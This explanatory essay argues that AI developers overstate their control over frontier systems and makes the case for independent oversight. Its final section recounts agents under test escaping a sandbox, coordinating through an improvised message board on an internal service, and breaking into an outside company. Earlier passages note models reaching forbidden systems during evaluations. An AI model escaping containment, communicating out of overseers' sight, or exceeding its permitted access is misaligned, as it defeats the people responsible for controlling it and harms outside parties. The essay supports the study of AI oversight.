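# Overstated Control over Powerful AI Systems and the Case for Strict Oversight of AI Projects

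## What does it mean to say that an AI system is under control?

A developer controls an AI system when it can keep the system within set limits, notice when the system exceeds them, and stop it. Overstated control is a belief or public claim that a developer has more control than the evidence supports. The overstatement may be an honest mistake, wishful thinking, or a lie. It matters most at frontier developers, the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models of their time, because outsiders can seldom check what those developers believe about their own systems. One proposed remedy is institutional oversight, in which people independent of a project's leaders supervise it, with a right to information and some power to require changes. Supporters of strict oversight think that the builders of a powerful and poorly understood technology should not be the only judges of whether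 they control it. Critics argue that such supervision makes projects slower and less inventive, and some doubt that AI is as hard to control as supporters think.

### How developers make a model

Ordinary software does what a person wrote it to do. If a food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver, a programmer wrote that feature. Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic, gives this example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

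Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out the full set of rules by which it will act. At its core is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, developers first run the network through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

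Training produces a file of billions of numbers, the model's weights. Amodei, quoting his colleague Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but the mechanisms that emerge are hard to predict or explain. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million "features", patterns of activity that match recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model, but he guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A developer therefore cannot rule out a behaviour by reading the weights. It has to test the model and observe what it does, and this works worst for detecting deception, because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers.

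An instruction can have effects that nobody chose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group deeply pessimistic about present methods, describes an example in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and Grok went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic remarks. Musk changed the instructions, without success, and complained that the problem was in the underlying model.

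### Agents, sandboxes and monitoring

Grok's failure was limited to the text it wrote. An agent can do more damage because it is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps, such as browsing the web, writing and running programs, and keeping notes for itself. People have less chance to step in before a mistake takes effect.

Developers therefore test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a system's actions from affecting anything outside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes sandbox escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw to reach systems it should not be able to access, from misconfigurations, in which people have set up the sandbox incorrectly. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling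 to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. A developer who looks only for sandbox escapes will miss misconfigurations like these.

Monitoring means checking what agents do, either during a task or after it. OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents reviews sessions after they end, so it can reveal a bad action but not prevent it. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how a second model examines the agent's tool use and internal reasoning, then sends suspicious cases to people. Anthropic has since added a check that works during the task. When it flags an attempt to probe or escape a test environment, it blocks the action from running, ends the task and alerts a human.

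Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be used this way first. Models in internal use may have different settings and privileged access to company systems. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), drug companies must send regulators detailed trial protocols before and during testing, while governments have little view of what AI companies run internally. Internal use can also expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

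### Testing a claim of control

The claim "We control this system" is too vague to check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It also distinguishes control from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. A fully aligned system would stay controllable, but good safeguards might also keep a misaligned one under control. A developer that vouches for a model's good character has therefore not shown that it could contain the model if that judgement proved wrong. To show that, the developer needs to answer three narrower questions.

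To say that an AI system is under control is to say that it stays within its limits. To support that claim, somebody must first write the limits down and then produce evidence from conditions close to real use. Such evidence is scarce. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of traits that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and found none with high external validity, meaning good grounds to think that the results would carry over to real deployment. They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Their evidence stops at models from mid-2025. A developer with a clean test record and a critic with an alarming experiment have much the same difficulty showing that their results apply to real use. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests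 from real use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so good behaviour in a test may not last beyond it.

Control depends partly on whether the developer would notice if the system departed from its intended behaviour. Developers can test this by planting known violations and measuring how many the monitors catch, and how quickly. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure for organisations that have nothing better. In a hypothetical case, monitoring covers 90% of an agent's activity and detects 80% of the violations there, and staff repair 90% of those detected. The company then deals with about 65% of violations, although each figure sounds respectable on its own.

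Control includes the developer's ability to stop the system in time. To do that, people must know that they should stop it, and Manheim and Homewood list among the common failures of control a harm that arrives faster than people can understand and react. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), quotes two writers who thought keeping control of an AI would be easy. Brian Clegg suggested that people could pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly expected engineers simply to change the algorithms of an AI whose decisions they disliked. Their view is reasonable for a system in one known building with attentive staff.

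These abilities can fail separately. With Grok, the limits failed publicly. Anthropic's failure was less visible. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents when it went back through its transcripts. That review may have been prompted largely by OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier that several of its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

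Some failures of control are also worse than others. Uuk and colleagues cite a scale that combines severity with persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. A "deviation" is low on both. Loss of control is "bounded" if it causes severe harm that people can still interrupt, and "strict" if they cannot easily do so.

### Control is one thing, oversight another

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, though laws and company policies often use the words interchangeably. They define control as operational: technical and management measures, taken before or while a system runs, that prevent failures. Examples are sandboxing, programmed limits and shutdown procedures. Oversight either reviews what has happened or works at the level of policy and governance. It includes audits, incident reports, liability for harm and red-teaming, in which testers attack a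 system to find its weaknesses. Their definition of oversight includes a management's review of its own work, whereas institutional oversight requires independence from the project's leaders.

Oversight, even by a well-informed outside supervisor, can prevent harm only if somebody can also control the system. For example, a red team may find that an agent can leave its sandbox, but the finding protects nobody until an engineer can close the gap or take the agent offline.

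Manheim and Homewood are equally critical of the phrase "human in the loop". A person who approves each decision adds little if the approval is a formality. The supervisor has to understand the system well enough to recognise an error, and often doesn't. When an AI model edits a large program, for instance, even the program's developers may not understand what each change will do, so a person watching the edits offers no real protection. Safeguards can also stop working when the way a system is used changes. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, which is no longer possible once the car carries only children. Manheim and Homewood conclude that neither control nor oversight is sufficient for systems that may pose risks nobody has thought of, a warning that applies to assurances from regulators as much as to those from companies.

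### Honest error, wishful thinking and knowing misstatement

A company that overstates its control may do so for quite different reasons, and a remedy that suits one can be useless against another.

Anthropic's test incidents look like honest mistakes. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Better information prevents this kind of mistake. Developers can test the connection instead of assuming it is closed, and they can tell one another what went wrong, as Anthropic did when it urged other developers to run similar reviews. Heavy punishment could do harm because it would teach people to keep quiet about their mistakes.

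In wishful thinking, people who want to proceed discount the warning signs they have. Bostrom foresaw a version of this in his discussion of tripwires, which are tests that shut a project down when the AI crosses some line. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, highlights the worry that developers would grow impatient with repeated interruptions and undermine the tripwires. Manheim and Homewood observe that firms have reasons not to search hard for failures. On their five-level scale of how well organisations supervise AI, the second level describes teams that wrongly claim to have dealt with a risk, or suggest that it is not yet serious enough to need safety measures. Safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe, can also encourage wishful thinking. *Open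 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that such arguments cannot exclude unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. More data will not help much if the same hopeful people interpret it. The decision to proceed, or at least a veto over it, has to go to someone who gains nothing from going ahead.

A company can also knowingly misstate how much control it has. The lowest level of Manheim and Homewood's scale covers "safety-washing", meaning controls that exist to give false assurance. An impartial reviewer can do little about this if the company's leaders choose what the reviewer sees. Countering it requires a right to demand records, protection for employees who speak up, and penalties.

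The three can look identical from outside. Manheim and Homewood point out that without public or externally reviewed documentation, a sincere claim of control is indistinguishable from safety-washing. This makes oversight hard to design. Rules that presume good faith will miss liars, but presuming bad faith burdens honest people and may discourage the candour on which everyone else depends.

### Bostrom's two agency problems

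Economists call the general difficulty of relying on someone else the principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) appoints another (the agent, which can be a person or an AI system) to act for it, but the agent has its own interests and knows things the principal does not. In Danaher's example for the IEET, a buyer hires someone to find a house and cannot tell how many houses that person really looked at.

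In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described two such problems in any project to build a machine far more intelligent than people. First, the sponsors, who might be a single investor or all of humanity, must be able to trust the developers. This problem is familiar, and Bostrom thought familiar methods would work, including background checks and several independent monitors and auditors. He granted that these methods slow the work and can stifle independent thought, and he expected that a project in a close race might skimp on them. Second, the developers must be able to trust the system. Bostrom called this the control problem and thought it needed new techniques, because a machine capable of strategic planning could behave well throughout testing and behave differently afterwards.

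Writers disagree about how far the analogy extends. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies agency theory and the law of agency to AI agents already in use, and finds the familiar problems of unequal information, discretion and loyalty, as well as limits to the usual remedies. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that nothing he knows of in the large academic literature on agency supports the prediction that more capable AI agents would ruin their principals. His objection concerns how bad the losses could get, and does not affect the more modest claim that a principal may receive a false report, which agency theory would predict.

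Overstated control involves both of Bostrom's problems. The public cannot inspect the system, so it relies on the developers' account of it. If the developers are wrong about the system, they will give a false account in good faith. Measures to make developers loyal, such as background checks or pay tied to the sponsors' interests, do not prevent this, because loyal people can be mistaken. If the developers are disloyal, they can hide a failure of control that they know about. In both cases, the sponsors need a way to learn about the system that does not depend on the project's leaders.

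### Early calls for oversight

Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and later head of OpenAI, was an early reader of Bostrom's book. In 2015 he published two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence. *Machine intelligence, part 1* recommends the book and calls the development of such machines "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The second post asks the US government "and all other governments" to regulate that development. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the second post to the first week of March.

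In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman proposed a new agency to watch for projects around the world. He wanted companies to show regulators their current capabilities from time to time, but not their methods. Beyond a certain point, the rules might restrict development to computers cut off from networks, require a human to approve each round of self-improvement, and have outside reviewers examine parts of the software. He answered the worry that regulation would give another country the lead by saying that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome American companies' head start and talent. He doubted that the safeguards would work against anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link". He thanked Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts.

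Both men went on to lead frontier developers, and others in the industry made similar admissions. MIRI quotes a 2023 statement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI that the company had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. In 2025, Amodei asked governments for lighter regulation than the agency Altman had proposed. He said companies should disclose their safety practices, but that the science of looking inside models was too young for the law to prescribe particular tests. In August 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, relayed a report by the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had paused training of a forthcoming model for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run until new safeguards were in place. Altman told Heath, "I think it is a good time to slow down."

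## How could a mistaken belief in control lead to serious harm?

A mistaken belief in control does no damage by itself. If a developer wrongly thinks that its sandbox is sealed, nothing bad happens when the model inside is too weak to do harm, or when a colleague tests the connection before the model starts work. For serious harm to follow, several things have to be true of the same project:

1. The system can do great harm.
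2. Its makers believe that they control it better than they do.
3. Their belief changes what they do. They test less, contain the system less strictly, or ignore warnings.
4. Nobody else corrects them in time.
5. The harm is hard to reverse.

The five premises are linked, because a developer in a hurry is more likely to misjudge its system and cut back on testing, and less likely to invite outsiders to look. A sceptic can still fairly object that five is a lot of premises. If each were as likely as not, all five would hold only about 3% of the time if they were independent, and more often given these links.

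The argument depends most on the premise that nobody else corrects the makers in time. Engineers have often misjudged powerful machines, and a mistake that somebody catches early is a normal part of the work. This premise is also the one that institutional oversight can most directly make false.

### Misjudging the system

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger describe an extreme case, a "prepotent" AI system, whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which people could not stop from doing so even if they all agreed to try. A system might become prepotent by outperforming the world's scientists and engineers combined, by copying itself and consuming resources too fast for anyone to respond, or by manipulating nations into giving up control. It would not have to be better than people at everything.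 A virus can kill a far more intelligent organism just by multiplying faster than the immune system can cope.

No AI system has done anything of the kind, and the argument holds even if none could. An agent that could break into hospital or bank computers would satisfy the first premise on a smaller scale. However, it matters less if developers misjudge a system that can do less harm.

Critch and Krueger also expect a prepotent system to be deadly by default. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complex food, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars, so most large changes to the planet would remove something that people need. This argument applies to a system deployed without any effort to make it safe, which no frontier developer plans to do, and Critch and Krueger do not claim to know how much effort would be enough. Their case that a misjudgement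 would do serious harm is stronger than their case that a catastrophe is likely.

Two of the scenarios involve something the developers fail to recognise. In "unrecognized prepotence", they underestimate the system's power. The system may gain that power after its release, while the developers are paying too little attention to how it interacts with the world. Or it may already have the power, and the developers either never test for it or get the wrong answer. In both cases, they have designed their safeguards for a weaker system. For example, a sandbox built for a model that is bad at finding software flaws may not contain one that finds them easily.

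In "unrecognized misalignment", the developers know or suspect that the system is prepotent and intend to use it for something good. They release it because they overestimate how well its behaviour will fit human interests.

Critch and Krueger think that a team that fails to recognize a system's power is also likely to have a misaligned system, because it did its safety work under false assumptions. In a comment on *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a post by Critch that includes some material cut from their report, a reader objected that misjudging a system's abilities and the system being misaligned are, in principle, separate matters. That is true, but if a team has badly misjudged what its system can do, outsiders have reason to doubt its other judgements about that system. The post discusses psychological biases, such as the illusion of control, that could make both errors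 more likely.

Testing may not reveal either error. Developers tend to discard or retrain systems that display alarming abilities, which could favour systems whose alarming abilities do not show up in tests. The result would look like deception even if the system had no intention to deceive.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that a developer has misjudged nothing, as far as it knows. It has a careful safety case, which puts the risk of a serious failure at 1 in 10,000. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. It is the probability of failure if the argument behind it is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and then the figure means very little. The full probability has two parts:

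P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 5% chance that the safety argument is flawed, and a 10% risk of failure if it is. Then:

P(failure) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005095

That is about 0.5%, roughly 51 times the risk the developer claims. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer halved the claimed risk to 1 in 20,000, the total would barely change.

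The total risk depends heavily on the 10% chance of failure if the argument is flawed. If that chance were only 0.1%, the total would be about 1.5 in 10,000, close to the original claim. Ord and colleagues call the chance of failure under a flawed argument the hardest number to estimate. A developer can lower it with a second line of defence, such as a way to shut the system off that works even if the first safeguard fails. A developer that has no idea what would happen if its argument were wrong cannot honestly claim that the risk is 1 in 10,000.

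The 5% chance of a flaw is a guess, but error rates in other fields can help us judge whether it is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also look at hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful but get drug doses wrong in roughly 1–2% of cases. Neither figure comes from AI, where safety cases are new and the systems are poorly understood, so 5% may well be generous to the developer.

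An argument can fail because the background theory is wrong, the model built on it leaves something out, or somebody miscalculates. The model was at fault in Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers, expert physicists who knew the stakes, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

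A flaw in a safety argument does not always mean danger, however. One safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions for billions of years. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be left to collect the evidence on a planet that had not survived. They corrected the argument and calculated a risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The conclusion was still right, but until then people had relied on reasoning that did not fully support it.

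The more extreme a probability estimate is, the less its precision adds, because the reasoning behind it could be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist discussing whether a later collider could create a dangerous black hole spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a human mistake somewhere in the reasoning is vastly larger.

Ord and colleagues accept that when a risk estimate is middling, a flaw in the argument behind it might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the estimate is close to zero, the true risk can't be much lower, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. By the same logic, doubt should lower an estimate that disaster is nearly certain, such as those of the most confident pessimists about AI.

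Others worry that the formula would forbid everything, since no argument is perfect. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar complaint, known as "Pascal's mugging", that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block any project by naming a large enough disaster. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That answer depends on the claims being sound, and they come from expert judgement rather than long records of accidents.

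The useful remedy is a second argument that the system is safe. Suppose another team makes its own case, also with a 5% chance of a flaw, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 as long as either case is sound. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both cases fail is 0.25%, and the total risk falls from about 51 in 10,000 to about 3.5 in 10,000. If the second team copies the developer's assumptions, the total risk may hardly fall. An outside reviewer therefore contributes much more by examining the system directly than by reading the developer's report and finding it convincing.

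Some researchers want developers to state such doubts openly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that safety cases usually make a yes-or-no claim, such as that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which leaves decision-makers unsure how much confidence to place in it. The paper proposes expressing confidence in the main claim as a probability, partly so that developers can see which doubts matter most.

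### How the belief changes what developers do

A wrong risk estimate can mislead even a company that takes safety seriously and weighs costs and benefits honestly. Suppose a failure would cost $10 billion and a $20 million safeguard would prevent it. If the risk of failure is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million, and the safeguard costs more than it saves. If the risk is 0.5%, the expected loss is $50 million, and the safeguard is worth buying. A company that believes the lower figure when the higher one is correct will decline to buy it.

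Precautions do not have to depend on how much control people believe they have, though. A company that runs the same tests on every model, and keeps every new agent offline until somebody has checked the sandbox, is protected even when its staff are overconfident. This is the strongest practical reason for rules that apply however confident staff are. Such rules are hardest to keep when they slow work down and a competitor is close behind.

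*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

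When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, one of *n* teams that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*).

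With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. If the five teams halve their enmity, the chance drops to 60%. A larger *μ* also lowers the risk, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

"Racing to the Precipice" has as its most surprising result that disaster becomes more likely as teams know more about capabilities. With two fully hostile teams and *μ* = 2, there is no disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, because both choose complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is about 33%, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to win. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance is about 42%, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

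This is a reason to doubt that more transparency is always safer. But it is an argument against telling rivals how strong each project is, and has no direct bearing on a supervisor who keeps that information confidential. The effect of telling rivals is also mixed. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk, since states compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart.

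Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* knows how much risk it is running and runs it anyway, so a race can end in disaster even if no team overstates its control. Misjudgement adds to the danger. If a team believes it has chosen a safety level of 0.9 but the true level is 0.7, the risk is 0.3, three times the 0.1 it accepted. Critch and Krueger add that a race makes teams more likely to fail to recognise that a system is powerful or that it is misaligned, because they take resources away from safety.

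In theory, competing firms do not always race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever their AI gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady pace. When the danger is high enough, holding back is a stable outcome and racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can be stable. Fear of disaster can therefore partly substitute for regulation. But firms can respond only to the danger they perceive, so if both overestimated their control, they might race in conditions where well-informed firms would hold back. Each firm also has to be able to tell whether the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk want to stop only if their rivals do, and when they cannot monitor one another well, the contest becomes a war of attrition.

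Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes an illustrative case in which three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race and about 4% under the limit. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario, so it is not a finding about real companies. The more useful result is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly.

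In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and the players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, though the statistical evidence was weaker. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is limited evidence of how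 companies would treat a danger to everyone.

### Why other developers' caution may not help

If one developer misjudges a system, others may not notice the mistake. Rivals have the expertise to spot it but seldom see inside each other's projects, and governments have little view of internal deployment. There may also be no time to act. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Critch and Krueger quote, worried about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene".

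Even a rival that reaches the right conclusion can usually do no more than hold back its own project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this is dangerous. They imagine several parties who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a step that affects the rest. Each judges independently whether the step is a good idea. If it is a bad idea, it still goes ahead as soon as one of them makes a big enough mistake. For *N* parties who each have a probability *p* of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does so is:

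P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the spread of rabbits in Australia, which had almost none in the wild in the mid-nineteenth century. Many people could have released them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. His decision was enough to cause this damage, no matter how many other landowners had decided against releasing rabbits.

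Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. It also notes that when bidders have different biases, the winner tends to be biased toward overestimating as well as unlucky. The same may be true of AI. The first developer to take a dangerous step is likely to be the most optimistic, so the public should discount its assurances more than those of a typical developer.

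The 41% figure depends on the developers making mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they hire from the same universities, use similar methods and read the same research. At the other extreme, all five might make the same judgement and be right or wrong together. The table compares the two cases, again with a 10% chance of error for each developer.

| Outcome | Independent judgements | Identical judgements |
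|---|---|---|
| At least one wrongly goes ahead | 41% | 10% |
| A majority wrongly approves | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five are wrong | 0.001% | 10% |

When developers' judgements are correlated, it is less likely that one of them takes the dangerous step by mistake, but more likely that nobody objects. If the five developers agreed to put such steps to a majority vote, the vote would cut the risk from 41% to under 1% if their judgements were independent, but would make no difference if their judgements were identical. Real developers fall somewhere in between. A regulator who relies on their tests and shares their assumptions adds little protection, because it will tend to make the same mistakes.

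A shared bias is more serious than random error. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that if people generally lean towards optimism, even a single decision-maker is likely to go ahead when it should not. A vote among several developers does not remove this danger if they are all optimists.

Developers who understand the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, a lone party should act whenever the step looks worthwhile at all, but with four parties, each should act only if the apparent benefit is at least as large as the typical error in its estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as afflicting every decision-maker, however careful. The correction is harder in practice, because a company would have to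 admit that its own estimate may be the overoptimistic one and accept a delay while others catch up.

A more basic objection is that people who act alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this case, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that history contains many valuable mavericks. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. An employee who reveals that an AI company has overstated its control is also acting alone, so a rule that everyone must conform would suppress one of the few ways to correct the company's claim.

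Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when any one person can block a project. If five independent reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe step dangerous, and each can stop it, the step has a 41% chance of being blocked. Strict oversight therefore needs a better way to settle disagreements than adding vetoes.

### When trial and error works

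The main objection to this argument is that overconfidence is normal in engineering. Builders of bridges, aircraft and software have trusted designs that failed, then investigated, fixed the fault and built better ones. If AI developers can do the same, a mistaken belief in control is a stage on the way to real control, and heavy supervision may only slow their learning.

In the earlier example, this can do more to support the developer's case than another month of calculation could. The developer claimed a risk of 1 in 10,000, but there was a 5% chance that its argument was flawed, in which case the risk was 10%. Suppose that whichever risk is correct applies independently to each run of the system. After 20 runs without a failure, the argument is much less likely to be flawed, since a 10% risk would probably have caused a failure by then. The chance of a flaw falls from 5% to about 0.6%,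 and the risk on the next run falls from about 0.5% to 0.07%.

But before the first run, there was about a 4.6% chance that at least one of the 20 would fail. That risk is minor if a failure means a corrupted file or a few hours offline, but if it means an irreversible catastrophe, the developer took an almost one-in-twenty chance of causing one to learn that its system was safe.

The record of clean runs also applies only to the system and conditions that produced it. A new model, or the same model with internet access, may fail in ways the old record could not have revealed. Developers release new models every few months, which leaves little time to build a record for each. Clean runs are even weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell it is being tested.

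Trial and error is reliable when failures are visible, small enough to survive, and similar to the larger failures they are meant to warn of. Many AI failures meet these conditions. OpenAI, for example, paused its long-horizon model after limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar approach for risks too rare to observe directly. If a risk estimate also implies how often smaller accidents should occur, people can check that rate against the record. An AI company that claims a very low risk of serious failure but keeps having minor escapes it did not expect has reason to doubt its estimate.

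A mathematical model built by the research group EleutherAI gives some support to the idea that warnings will come. It describes how people might lose control over the AI systems that help to develop new ones. It centres on the share of AI work that is "uncooperative", meaning roughly that it makes later systems harder to oversee. In most simulated failures this share rises smoothly, with no single moment at which control passes to the machines, and visible misbehaviour usually rises too. This supports the view that people can correct mistakes as they go.

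The warnings are imperfect, however. For every simulated path that ended well, EleutherAI found one that looked almost the same but ended badly. Smooth failure can also be quick. On the median failing path in its model, uncooperative behaviour passes 20% around 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much as people do to building new AI. In the fastest failures, this takes about five months. The group stresses that its parameters are uncertain and its model is less rigorous than academic work. But if the fast cases are at all realistic, an overseer that needs a year to investigate a warning will finish too late.

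## What happened when OpenAI believed it had contained its agents?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since late May but did not connect their agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it left out some of the safeguards used in its public products and relied on the sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated this sandbox.

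OpenAI published that account on 26 August together with a longer technical report, and the two are the main sources on who in the company knew what. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, covers what the agents did but not OpenAI's earlier incidents or OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI names no individuals and had reasons to present its conduct favorably, but the embarrassing parts of what it disclosed are easier to believe.

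### What a team saw in late May

On 12 May, an agent looking for a file left a note in an internal service that supplied agents with software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work offline and apart from one another, but both limits failed.

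At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI does not explain whom the team told or what the team concluded, and it mentions no decision to stop anything. In terms of the three parts of control, the limits had failed, somebody had noticed, and nobody used the power to stop.

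This inaction may have made the later attack more likely. The research model that later led the attack was in training while the message board and the internet access existed. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trick that earns a reward. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to this model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during the run. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in July.

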